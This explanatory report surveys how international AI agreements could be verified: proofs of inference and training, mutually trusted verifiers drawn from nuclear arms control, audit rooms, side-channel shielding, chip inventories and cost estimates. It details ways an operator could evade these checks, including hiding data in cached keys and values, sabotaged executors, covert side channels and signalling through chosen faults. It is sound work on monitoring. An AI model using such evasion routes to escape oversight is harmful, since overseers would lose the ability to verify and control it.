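In response, the researcher proposed that the operator also publish hashes of the stored keys and values. A proof could then take these as given and cover only the step that produced the newest token. But the researcher then corrected the original estimate, because a false step could now hide data in its new keys and values as well as in the token. For Kimi K3, the new keys and values take up roughly 30 KB per token, so a billion false steps could hide about 30 TB.

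The researcher still didn't find this too bad, but it looks like a serious weakness, because thirty terabytes is more than the entire training state of a trillion-parameter model. Keys and values normally stay inside the racks, so a cap on outside traffic would keep most of this data from leaving the building. But the data could help an operator carry a secret computation from one step to the next. To prevent this, the inspecting party might have to combine single-step proofs with memory wipes or occasional proofs of a whole conversation.

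Proof software can also contain mistakes. Programmers have sometimes left out a condition that the proof was supposed to check, which lets someone prove a false statement undetected. And most existing systems replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on a fixed scale, so the operator would be proving a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, and the result might not match the recorded reply.

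### Proofs for permitted training

If an agreement allows some training, inspectors need proof that the training followed the declared plan. Existing systems can produce such proof only for small jobs. One of them, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows how to combine proofs of many steps into one. The combined proof can also show that the operator followed rules about its training data.

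*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes extending such proofs to frontier pretraining. The developer would first commit to the model's design, the training data and the starting parameters. During the run, it would commit to six intermediate results per layer at every step, and network taps would independently record the traffic between servers. When an auditor challenged a step, the developer would load the saved parameters, repeat the step on its own chips and feed the intermediate values into the proof software. The software would check that these values matched the earlier commitments, then test random pieces of the arithmetic using the same rounding as the chips.

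Checking a sample avoids proving the entire computation, which explains most of the savings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, mainly because the chips would have to produce repeatable results. They contrast this with an earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because their percentage leaves out the cost of making the proofs.

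They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several datacenters, which excludes much of current frontier training. The part that checks rounded arithmetic might be useful sooner at a site that only runs existing models, because a proof of inference doesn't have to cover a backward pass or optimizer update.

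## Building verifiers that both sides can rely on

Recomputing a record proves little if one side thinks the other has rigged the machine that does it. Network taps and checking machines are both server verifiers, devices in or beside the racks that gather or check evidence of what the hardware is doing. Because these devices are in the operator's building, the inspecting party fears that the operator will falsify their output. The operator fears that the devices will leak its model parameters, code or customers' conversations.

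Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem for decades. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* explains that the host country and the inspectors must trust a measuring device at the same time, but for different reasons. For a datacenter, the two fears lead to a list of requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | Who needs it most |
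|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The device is the agreed one, and its messages really come from it | Inspecting party |
| Integrity | Its results are correct even if the operator tries to interfere | Inspecting party |
| Confidentiality | Only the agreed information gets out | Operator |
| Evidence of tampering | Opening or altering the device leaves traces | Both |
| Safe failure | A fault neither releases secrets nor counts as a pass | Both |
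| Inspectability | Both sides can examine how it works | Both |
| Secure installation and power | Neither side can alter the device while installing it or control it through its power supply | Both |

It is hard to design a verifier that fails safely for both sides. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design with a "security watchdog" that activates if, for example, someone opens the enclosure. A device that shuts down at that point protects the operator's data, but the inspecting party must then treat the missing result as a failed check. Otherwise, the operator could avoid an unwelcome result by disturbing the device.

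The last requirement is the least developed. Cankaya's open questions include how to install taps and audit machines securely and how to power them. Whoever controls the power supply can switch a device off, and hidden signals can travel along power cables.

### Why two rivals can't easily share a chip

The simplest solution would be a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya advises giving this goal very low priority, because nobody can reliably show that a modern chip contains nothing harmful.

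Someone could alter the chip during manufacture. Researchers have built a hidden fault into a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give each part its electrical properties. The change adds no circuits and leaves the layout as designed, so it is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) also warns that attackers can manipulate hardware below the transistor level.

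Attackers have many other opportunities to tamper with hardware along the supply chain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker might hide a flaw in a circuit design that the manufacturer bought from another company, or swap the silicon inside the package, and a software update can't fix either.

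A trustworthy processor would still depend on other parts. A tap, for example, needs a transceiver with its own signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya says securing the supply chain of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one country's security agencies have to trust the result. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the basic step of checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design still needs research.

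Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace the old ones. A separate processor can be much slower than the AI chip it monitors, which is an advantage because Scher and Thiergart see little precedent for a fast processor that both sides trust.

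### What nuclear inspectors managed to build

A warhead inspector can measure an object's radiation to help confirm that it is a real warhead, but detailed measurements would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a system that takes the measurement, analyzes it internally and displays only a simple result such as "pass" or "fail".

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed one of these systems in 1988, in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, by Vanier, Zuhoski and other American and Russian researchers, describes the prototype from the early 1990s, which had a single digital circuit board designed to perform only a few functions. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, the system verified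 warheads and their components in exercises run by the US energy and defense departments. These exercises showed that the method could work, but not that a rival country would accept the result.

Sandia National Laboratories developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored template. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues describe how its divided hardware keeps classified data away from the output that inspectors see.

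Even this specialized instrument had weaknesses. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* explains that the component that processed the detector's pulses was outside the protected enclosure, and that another component held data that nobody could authenticate as software. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third, in which a "red side" handles all the secrets and a "black side" lets only harmless messages through. Sandia was still improving an instrument with one narrow task more than 20 years after building the first version.

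*Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons institute VNIITF evaluated Sandia's trusted processor and then began developing its own. In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla describes the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that can be authenticated as the central problem. Cankaya goes further, saying that three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics failed at anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

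Some researchers responded by using older electronics or none at all. The *Vintage electronics* paper takes the first approach, presumably because an old, simple processor is easier to understand and unlikely to contain a trap meant for a future treaty. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) passed neutrons through objects and recorded them with non-electronic detectors. This method can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, describes another method that protects the secret information without electronics or software.

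Datacenter inspectors need computers, because their evidence is digital and checking it requires running a very large model. But they can limit the parts that both sides must trust to ones as simple as a piece of glass.

### Two sets of computers joined by simple optics

In Cankaya's alternative, each side brings its own trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for that side's conclusion to hold. Neither side has to trust the other's computers. Aarne and Petrie's proposed dual guarantee processors for AI chips use a similar principle, but Cankaya's version is meant for existing datacenters.

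The only parts that both sides must trust have no computing ability. The most important is the optical splitter, which copies the signal on a fiber. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibers together, and an inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. Another is the optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. If examining a part would destroy it, the design should let staff replace it quickly, so that either side can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

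The inspecting party sends an audit request to the operator's site over a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. An isolator between them blocks returning light, and the operator uses splitters to check that none gets through.

Messages to the inspecting party need more protection, because a device built by that party could hide secrets in the signal. The operator already gets a copy of every hash that a tap sends and compares it with its own calculation. In Cankaya's design, the hash also passes through the operator's relay, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back to remove information hidden in the light. The relay sends the hash on in batches or at random times, which removes information hidden in the timing. A splitter then returns a copy of the relayed signal to the inspecting party's tap, which confirms that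 the operator hasn't changed the hash.

The tap would detect a hash forged by the operator, and the operator would detect a message added by the tap. But if the devices disagree, the alarm has to reach the inspecting party from a building that the operator controls. Cankaya hasn't settled how to send it securely. A steady flow of signed hashes would help, because the inspecting party would notice if it stopped.

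Both sides sometimes need random numbers that neither has chosen, for example to overwrite the free fields in packet headers. The *Fingerprinting* paper uses a digital coin flip. Each side picks a number and hands over a commitment to it, and only then do they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit:

shared number = operator's number XOR inspecting party's number

XOR gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. If at least one side picks its number at random, the result is random. The commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so packets don't have to wait. Both sides can confirm through splitters that the tap used the right numbers.

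*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another design that takes this approach, in which the inspecting party's equipment records commitments to traffic and neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader of Cankaya's proposal objected that states would at least need a trusted way to track chips, since they could build datacenters in secret. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it outside his design.

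### Directing a fast machine without trusting it

Comparing two hashes takes very little computing, but rerunning a trillion-parameter model quickly takes AI chips, which are far too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore divides the work between a small trusted device, the instructor, and a fast untrusted machine, the executor:

1. The instructor receives the recorded prompt, the settings and the output that the operator claims the model produced.
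2. It sends the executor everything except the claimed output.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its result.
4. The instructor compares this result with the claimed output.

Withholding the claimed output from the executor prevents a sabotaged executor from returning that output without running the model. The instructor only has to store, forward and compare data, so engineers could build it from simple programmable circuits and mathematically prove that its logic is correct.

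TrustGuard, a research design, offers some precedent. A small "sentry" checks the work of an untrusted processor and releases the results only if they are correct. The prototype sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers few enough for formal proof. But TrustGuard relies on a single trusted sentry, whereas a treaty would need one for each side.

Withholding the answer doesn't help if it also appears in the data that the executor receives. An operator that had sabotaged the executor might hide the false output in the recorded prompt. The inspecting party could make this harder by buying executors from different suppliers and choosing one at random for each check. The method also needs recomputation to be nearly exact, because an executor that rounds differently would fail the comparison even if nobody had sabotaged it.

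### Inside the audit room

The audit room combines these parts. Cankaya recommends at least three independent systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. Each is a small cluster with its own air gap, meaning it connects to the outside only through the controlled links. All of them are inside the operator's datacenter, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

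Splitters deliver the same audit request and records to all three systems, and each system runs the whole audit separately. A result leaves the room only if the three verdicts agree. A clean result might contain only the hashes that the inspecting party asked about, while a violation might add the hashes of the suspicious data. Short, fixed messages leave little space to hide other information.

The three systems should differ as much as possible in hardware, software and suppliers, because a flaw common to all of them could defeat the whole arrangement. They would probably need some of the same AI software, and only a few companies make fast AI chips, so full independence may not be possible. Cankaya would trust a chip only if the country relying on it had made and assembled it domestically, however carefully inspectors had examined it. The instructor can help here because more countries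 can make a basic chip for comparing data than can make an advanced AI chip.

Requiring agreement protects the operator well, because the inspecting party's system can't release anything by itself. But it also lets the operator's system block a guilty verdict by disagreeing with the others. Cankaya addresses this by having any disagreement trigger an investigation. The third system would help investigators decide which machine to examine first if two of the three results matched. The match wouldn't prove the remaining result wrong, because the third party might be secretly helping one side.

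Nobody has built such a room for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure in its list of missing infrastructure. Most of the individual techniques already exist. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use redundant computers that compare results before acting, but engineers designed these systems mainly to handle accidental faults.

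### Guards, seals and laboratory tests

None of these devices is safe if the operator can secretly open, rewire or replace it. The attacks on commercial secure chips in 2025 all relied on physical access, so physically protecting the equipment is as important as designing it well.

Some forms of protection are much closer to ready than others:

| Protection | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
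| Guards, cameras and access control | In routine use | Guards may take bribes, and cameras need protection too |
| Tamper-evident seals | In use, but of uncertain strength | Can create false confidence |
| X-ray comparison with a known good part | Established for finding counterfeit electronics | Would probably miss changes to dopants |
| Taking random parts to a laboratory | Possible now | Destroys expensive parts and may still miss a hidden change |
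| Physically unclonable functions | Small-scale tests | Limited evidence against skilled attackers |
| Enclosures that react to intrusion | Designed for nuclear instruments, still in development for AI servers | Must let in power, cooling and data |

*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written from the viewpoint of people who test security products for weaknesses, says tamper-indicating seals and information barriers are at particular risk of becoming "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them safer. Seals can still be useful, but both sides should let experts try to defeat them before relying on them.

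Better seals are possible. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey also written by Cankaya, suggests embedding electronics in clear resin with reflective particles. The inspecting party would record the particles' random pattern and check it at later visits. This could expose tampering after manufacture, but it would not protect against a device that was already compromised when the resin was poured.

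A physically unclonable function uses the same idea on a smaller scale. It identifies a device by tiny manufacturing differences that are hard to copy, so there is no stored key to steal. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, recognized individual AI chips this way with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Philippe and d'Errico built a proof of concept for a neutron sensor that is itself unclonable. A matching fingerprint shows that a device is the same one as before, but not that the information it reports is true.

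Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary, so he relies mainly on people and cameras. Inspectors would continuously monitor who enters, which equipment they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. They would also check random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals. To guard against bribery and coercion, teams would include people of different backgrounds who watch each other.

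Laboratory tests could deter more elaborate attacks, because the operator wouldn't know which part would be taken or what the laboratory could find. But MIRI assumes a rack costs $4 million, so dismantling ten could destroy $40 million of equipment. If all ten were clean, then by the usual sampling formula inspectors could be 95% confident only that no more than 26% of the site's racks contained hidden changes, even if the laboratory found every change it looked for.

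Small parts are cheaper to test. If inspectors tested 300 randomly chosen splitters or network cards and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of that kind of part was altered. Parts with memory could contain the operator's secrets, so the operator would want to wipe or remove the memory first. MIRI is unsure whether a determined attacker could still hide something from a full teardown.

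### Blocking signals that bypass the taps

A tap is useless if data can leave by another route, called a side channel. The operator might use radio waves, power cables, vibrations, cooling pipes or a hidden optical fiber. These channels can be fast. In one published experiment, ordinary computer memory sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall.

Defenders can use a formula from information theory that limits the speed of any channel:

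C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. Defenders can weaken the signal with enclosures and filters, or add noise. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, they need to make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal.

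Some metal enclosures built to a US security standard reportedly weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. But a rack needs openings for cables, water and air, which make that level of shielding hard to achieve. MIRI therefore suggests a cheaper sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with bends in the ducts and a jammer that adds radio noise inside.

The noise could also hide a forbidden signal from the inspecting party's own sensors. MIRI proposes either pausing the jammer at unpredictable moments so that the sensors can detect signals, or having the sensors subtract the noise, whose exact pattern the inspecting party knows. Ordinary radio equipment has already reduced its own noise about 8,000-fold by subtraction. The sensors would send the inspecting party only an alarm, since a detailed recording might reveal the operator's secrets.

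Other routes need different defenses:

- **Power cables:** Filters remove fast signals, and added noise covers the slower ones that the filters let through.
- **Pipes and cooling water:** Electrical grounding stops voltage signals. Letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank breaks the path for sound.
- **Vibration:** Gaps between racks and soft mounts underneath them block sound traveling through metal and concrete.
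- **Optical fiber:** A relay controlled by the inspecting party converts all outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, and inspectors search for undeclared fibers.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and laboratory tests. Its most uncertain part is the price of the power filters, because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand in small numbers. The proposal is based on a three-week study, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to want experts to try to defeat a prototype before the parties trust it.

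### Why a few kilobits may be acceptable

Blocking every bit would be extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. MIRI instead accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second, since a terabyte of parameters would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit per second. Training over such a channel would also be impractical, because a single compressed update of 27 GB, the size estimated for the example model, would take almost seven years to send at one kilobit per second.

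However, the limit has to apply to the whole building. MIRI's enclosures each surround eight racks, so the example site would need 125. If every enclosure leaked one kilobit per second and each sent a different part of the model, all the parameters could get out in about two years. The site would need a second barrier around the building, or a much lower limit for each enclosure. A lower limit might be difficult to meet, because MIRI hopes to restrict each power cable to tens of bits per second and counts 64 cables for every eight racks. At 20 bits per second each, the cables alone would carry 1.3 kilobits per second from each enclosure.

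Text also fits through a slow channel. A channel of one kilobit per second can carry about 57 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 200,000. An operator could therefore run a model in secret and send out a short but valuable answer. The *Fingerprinting* paper recognizes this risk and says inspectors would also need to check how the chips' computing capacity was used.

The audit room needs a far stricter limit because the danger is reversed there, with the inspecting party's own programmable machines handling the operator's parameters, code and training data. At one kilobit per second, a valuable algorithm that fits on one page, or about 20,000 bits, could leak in 20 seconds. To keep the leak below one page a year, the operator would have to limit the channel to less than one bit every 26 minutes.

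At that scale, a malicious device could send information even through apparent equipment faults. Suppose the room performs 3,000 audits a day and the two sides tolerate three faults a day. The device could choose which three audits to spoil from about 4.5 billion possible combinations. Each day's choice would convey 32 bits, enough to send the page in less than two years. The two sides would therefore have to agree on an especially low maximum fault rate for this room.

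The audit room could be as small as three racks, so the operator could afford heavy shielding and close guarding that would be impractical for 1,000 racks. The number of rooms is harder to decide. A room in every datacenter would keep the data on site but give the inspecting party more places to attempt a leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send their most valuable secrets out of their own secure datacenters.

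## Covering every large cluster: inventory, cost, schedule and readiness

Guarding one datacenter well achieves little if a rival has another that nobody knows about. A worldwide agreement would therefore have to start by counting existing AI chips. Governments would then set the cluster size at which the rules apply, register the chips or move them to approved sites, install and test the checking devices, and begin regular operation.

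The Plan A scenario fits much of this into one year. In Hamamoto's summary, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the owners of major datacenters and their suppliers publicly declare large purchases and sales, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops. Existing models keep running while crews fit the datacenters with devices that check for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, also proposes building up from present conditions in stages.

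### Counting chips from sales records

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Hamamoto says 2,800 H100-equivalents would be 0.001% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario, which implies a total of 280 million. That total is a projection for 2029, and today's is probably much smaller. For comparison, Google had about 3 million in late 2025. If each chip at the example site counts as one H100, the scenario's total would fill about 3,900 such sites.

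Sales records are the natural place to start an inventory of AI chips, because few companies design or manufacture the chips. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant datacenters that are hard to hide and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

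According to Hamamoto, the scenario itself uses a different number, about 1%, for the computing power that investigators can't trace to a final location. This is mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images lead investigators to half of the missing chips. To find the remaining 0.5%, governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

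A reader's comment on *Plan A*, a list of further research the scenario's team would like to see, quotes a third estimate from one of the scenario's supplements. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the US government carried out its part competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of the scenario's total. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

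All these figures are forecasts about an agreement that doesn't exist, and nobody has tested them by counting chips. Alexander also goes too far in concluding that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be at inspected sites, because 1.5% of the world's chips could be a much larger share of China's chips.

Even half a percent, or 1.4 million hidden chips, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours at the speed assumed for the example site. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research, which the team is unsure about. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing slows AI's self-improvement sixfold, with a range of 3.5 to 8.

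### What smuggling does to the records

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how unreliable sales records can be. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the resale market inside China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other.

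Earlier attempts had much less data. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade records can reveal individual routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each, or less than 0.1% of Epoch's median.

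Comparing imports with the chips in a datacenter may be more productive. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia products from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch suggests that the company's Malaysian datacenters contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Inspectors with a right of entry could determine within days whether chips were missing.

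The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could then declare them under an agreement. But American sales records would be little help in checking that declaration. The amnesty in the scenario would also have to cover the smugglers and their customers.

### Power lines, satellite images and people

Chips missing from the records still need electricity. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the example site needs 100 megawatts, and the 1.4 million hidden chips would need about 2 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a hidden project of that size would probably still have to be spread over many sites. A cluster of 2,800 H100s needs only about 4 megawatts, and plenty of factories use that much. Electricity records can help find large clusters, but will produce many false leads for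 small ones.

Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and new power lines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with public claims about a datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and activity on the ground, and concluded that nobody should rely on announcements and permits alone. But the researchers already knew where both sites were. Finding an unknown cluster inside an old factory or underground would be much harder.

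Inspectors can also test the register by visiting randomly chosen chips and comparing their serial numbers with the entries. If all 3,000 checks in a sample succeed, the usual sampling formula gives 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the registered chips are missing from their listed locations. These checks can't find chips that were never registered.

Those chips may be discovered only if somebody reports them. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87%, but it falls to 18% if only 20 people know. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

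### Six approaches that back each other up

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as declared, that it was within the rules, that no undeclared work was done at known sites, and that no large clusters are hidden. The paper describes six largely independent approaches, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The authors interviewed 18 experts to check their findings.

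| Approach | Main contribution | Main weakness | What could cover the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what the chips did | Designers can't easily fix a flaw after manufacture | Devices outside the chip |
| Network taps | A record to compare with the declared work | Some traffic never reaches a tap | Power readings and chip records |
| Power and other physical sensors, with recomputation | An estimate of total work | Small jobs fit within the margin of error | Chip records and taps |
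| Whistleblower programs | Reports of false declarations or hidden sites | Accomplices may stay loyal | Intelligence work |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts that justify a closer look | People can lie successfully | Technical records |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's consent | Third parties can't easily check it | An inspection of the suspected site |

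The overlap matters because a cheat will exploit the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation in three of the tasks but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a cheat would hide a cluster, and the overall chance of detection would be close to 40%. Three independent ways of finding hidden clusters, each with a 40% chance of success, would raise it to 78%.

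The approaches overlap least for hidden clusters. Sensors and taps are useless in a building that inspectors haven't found. Chips that block forbidden work would help wherever they were, but according to the study, somebody would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters. For existing chips, inspectors would depend heavily on records, satellite images, informants and spies. These sources can also fail together, for example if a security service controls both the records and the staff.

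According to the study, the approaches that rely on people will probably be ready first because they need relatively little preparation, while the technical ones could be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress.

### Choosing which clusters to cover

The study defines a cluster as large-scale if a single party controls the computing power of thousands of advanced chips, even if the chips are spread over many locations. If the threshold applied to each site instead, a company could avoid it by renting several small buildings. The study adds that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since the leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

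The Plan A scenario first covers buyers of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $100 million. Within a year, it covers every company with more than 0.001% of world computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. At the example site's speed, a cluster just under the first threshold could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than four months, while one just under the second would need nearly 14 months.

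The lower threshold, 0.001% of the world's computing power, means more inspections. At most 100,000 owners could reach it, and the real number would be far smaller because a few companies own so much of the computing power. But if a government secretly coordinated 100 companies just below the threshold, they would together have about 0.1% of the world's computing power, which alone would match the scenario's optimistic figure for all hidden computing.

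The threshold will also have to fall over time, because better chips and algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips. Alexander warns that agreements between states that don't trust each other would become impossible once academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous model.

### Moving chips and tracking where they are

In Alexander's account of Plan A, both countries move nearly all their chips to licensed datacenters, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can inspect them. Large datacenters could presumably become whitesites without moving their chips. Smaller clusters would be cheaper to guard if their owners brought them together, but the move would interrupt service and give dishonest owners a chance to hide some chips.

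A chip can help prove where it is by answering signed messages from servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a signal reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. An operator can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its signing key. The method can show roughly which country a chip is in, but not which building. Inspectors would have to investigate any chip that stopped responding, and in a large stock, ordinary faults would often be the reason.

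In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported advanced chips. A congressional committee recommended passing the bill as part of an anti-smuggling package. It wouldn't cover Chinese chips or American chips that are not exported. A treaty would need the same checks on both sides, and inspectors would still have to visit sites with old chips that lack a secure key.

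### What the equipment would cost

At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack, the example site's 1,000 racks cost $4 billion. The published estimates for the separate devices give a rough total for an inference-only site with no backend network:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend taps | Cankaya's parts estimate, with one tap per rack | About $1 million |
| Storage taps | 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost | $12–20 million |
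| Enclosures against hidden signals | MIRI's estimate for each group of eight racks | $4–19 million |
| Checking machines | Three to ten racks | $12–40 million |
| Disks for a year of records | Tokens only, or complete traffic | $0.2–19 million |
| **Total** | | **$30–99 million** |

The equipment would total 0.7% to 2.5% of the hardware cost. It would easily meet a 10% ceiling if negotiators set one, but would meet an ideal of 1% only near the bottom of that range. These estimates exclude labor, spare parts and the cost of designing the devices. Guards add a yearly expense. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so 20 posts would need about 100, which comes to $10 million a year at $100,000 per person.

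Lost output could cost more than all the equipment. A 5% slowdown from software that makes results repeatable wastes the equivalent of $200 million of racks, and a daily 43-minute memory wipe wastes another $120 million. Adding the equipment brings the total to between 9% and 10.5%, around the 10% ceiling. Research that makes checking less disruptive may therefore save more money than cheaper taps would.

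Hamamoto's figures imply a price of about $6,400 per H100-equivalent in the scenario, or $1.8 trillion for the world's whole stock. Equipping all of it at the same percentages would cost $13 billion to $45 billion. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that 4 million H100s, a small part of such a stock, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

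Buyers might hardly notice the expense. According to a guess in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. A 3% increase would cancel about a month of that decline. The guess covers only chip prices, not the output lost to checking.

### Crews and months

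Nobody has published a measured installation time for a whole site. Suppose a crew of four needs one working day per rack to disconnect the backend, fit the tap, close the enclosure and test the result. Ten crews would finish the example site in 100 working days, or about five months. If each rack were out of service for one day, the site would lose 0.3% of a year's output.

Guards and cameras should arrive first, so that nobody can remove chips or hide equipment before the other devices arrive. Crews could unplug the backend next, since that is quick, and then fit the taps and checking machines. Inspectors would test the whole system with known workloads, including some deliberate violations, before regular operation begins.

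At the example site's density, the scenario's 280 million H100-equivalents would fill 3.9 million racks. Finishing them in a year of 250 working days would take 15,600 crews, or about 62,000 people. If racks in 2029 had ten times the computing power, 6,200 people would be enough. The technical work seems manageable for an industry of this size. Finding thousands of installers whom both sides accept may be harder, since anyone who fits a tap could also sabotage it.

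Published lead times differ mainly because they refer to different equipment:

| Equipment | Claimed lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First system from existing parts | Weeks or months | Cankaya |
| Secure limits on network speed | About a year | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| Monitoring technology for whitesites | One to two years | *Introducing Plan A* |
| Secure processors and enclosures for existing servers | One to three years | Scher and Thiergart |
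| New chips with stronger security | Two to five years | Scher and Thiergart |

Alexander discloses that he recently recommended grants to organizations developing the monitoring technology, so he probably knows the work well but may also be inclined to optimism. *Plan A* describes the capacity to retrofit sites for inference-only use as partly in progress. Harack, however, finds that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions. An agreement that limited only large training runs could probably start sooner than one that controlled every model.

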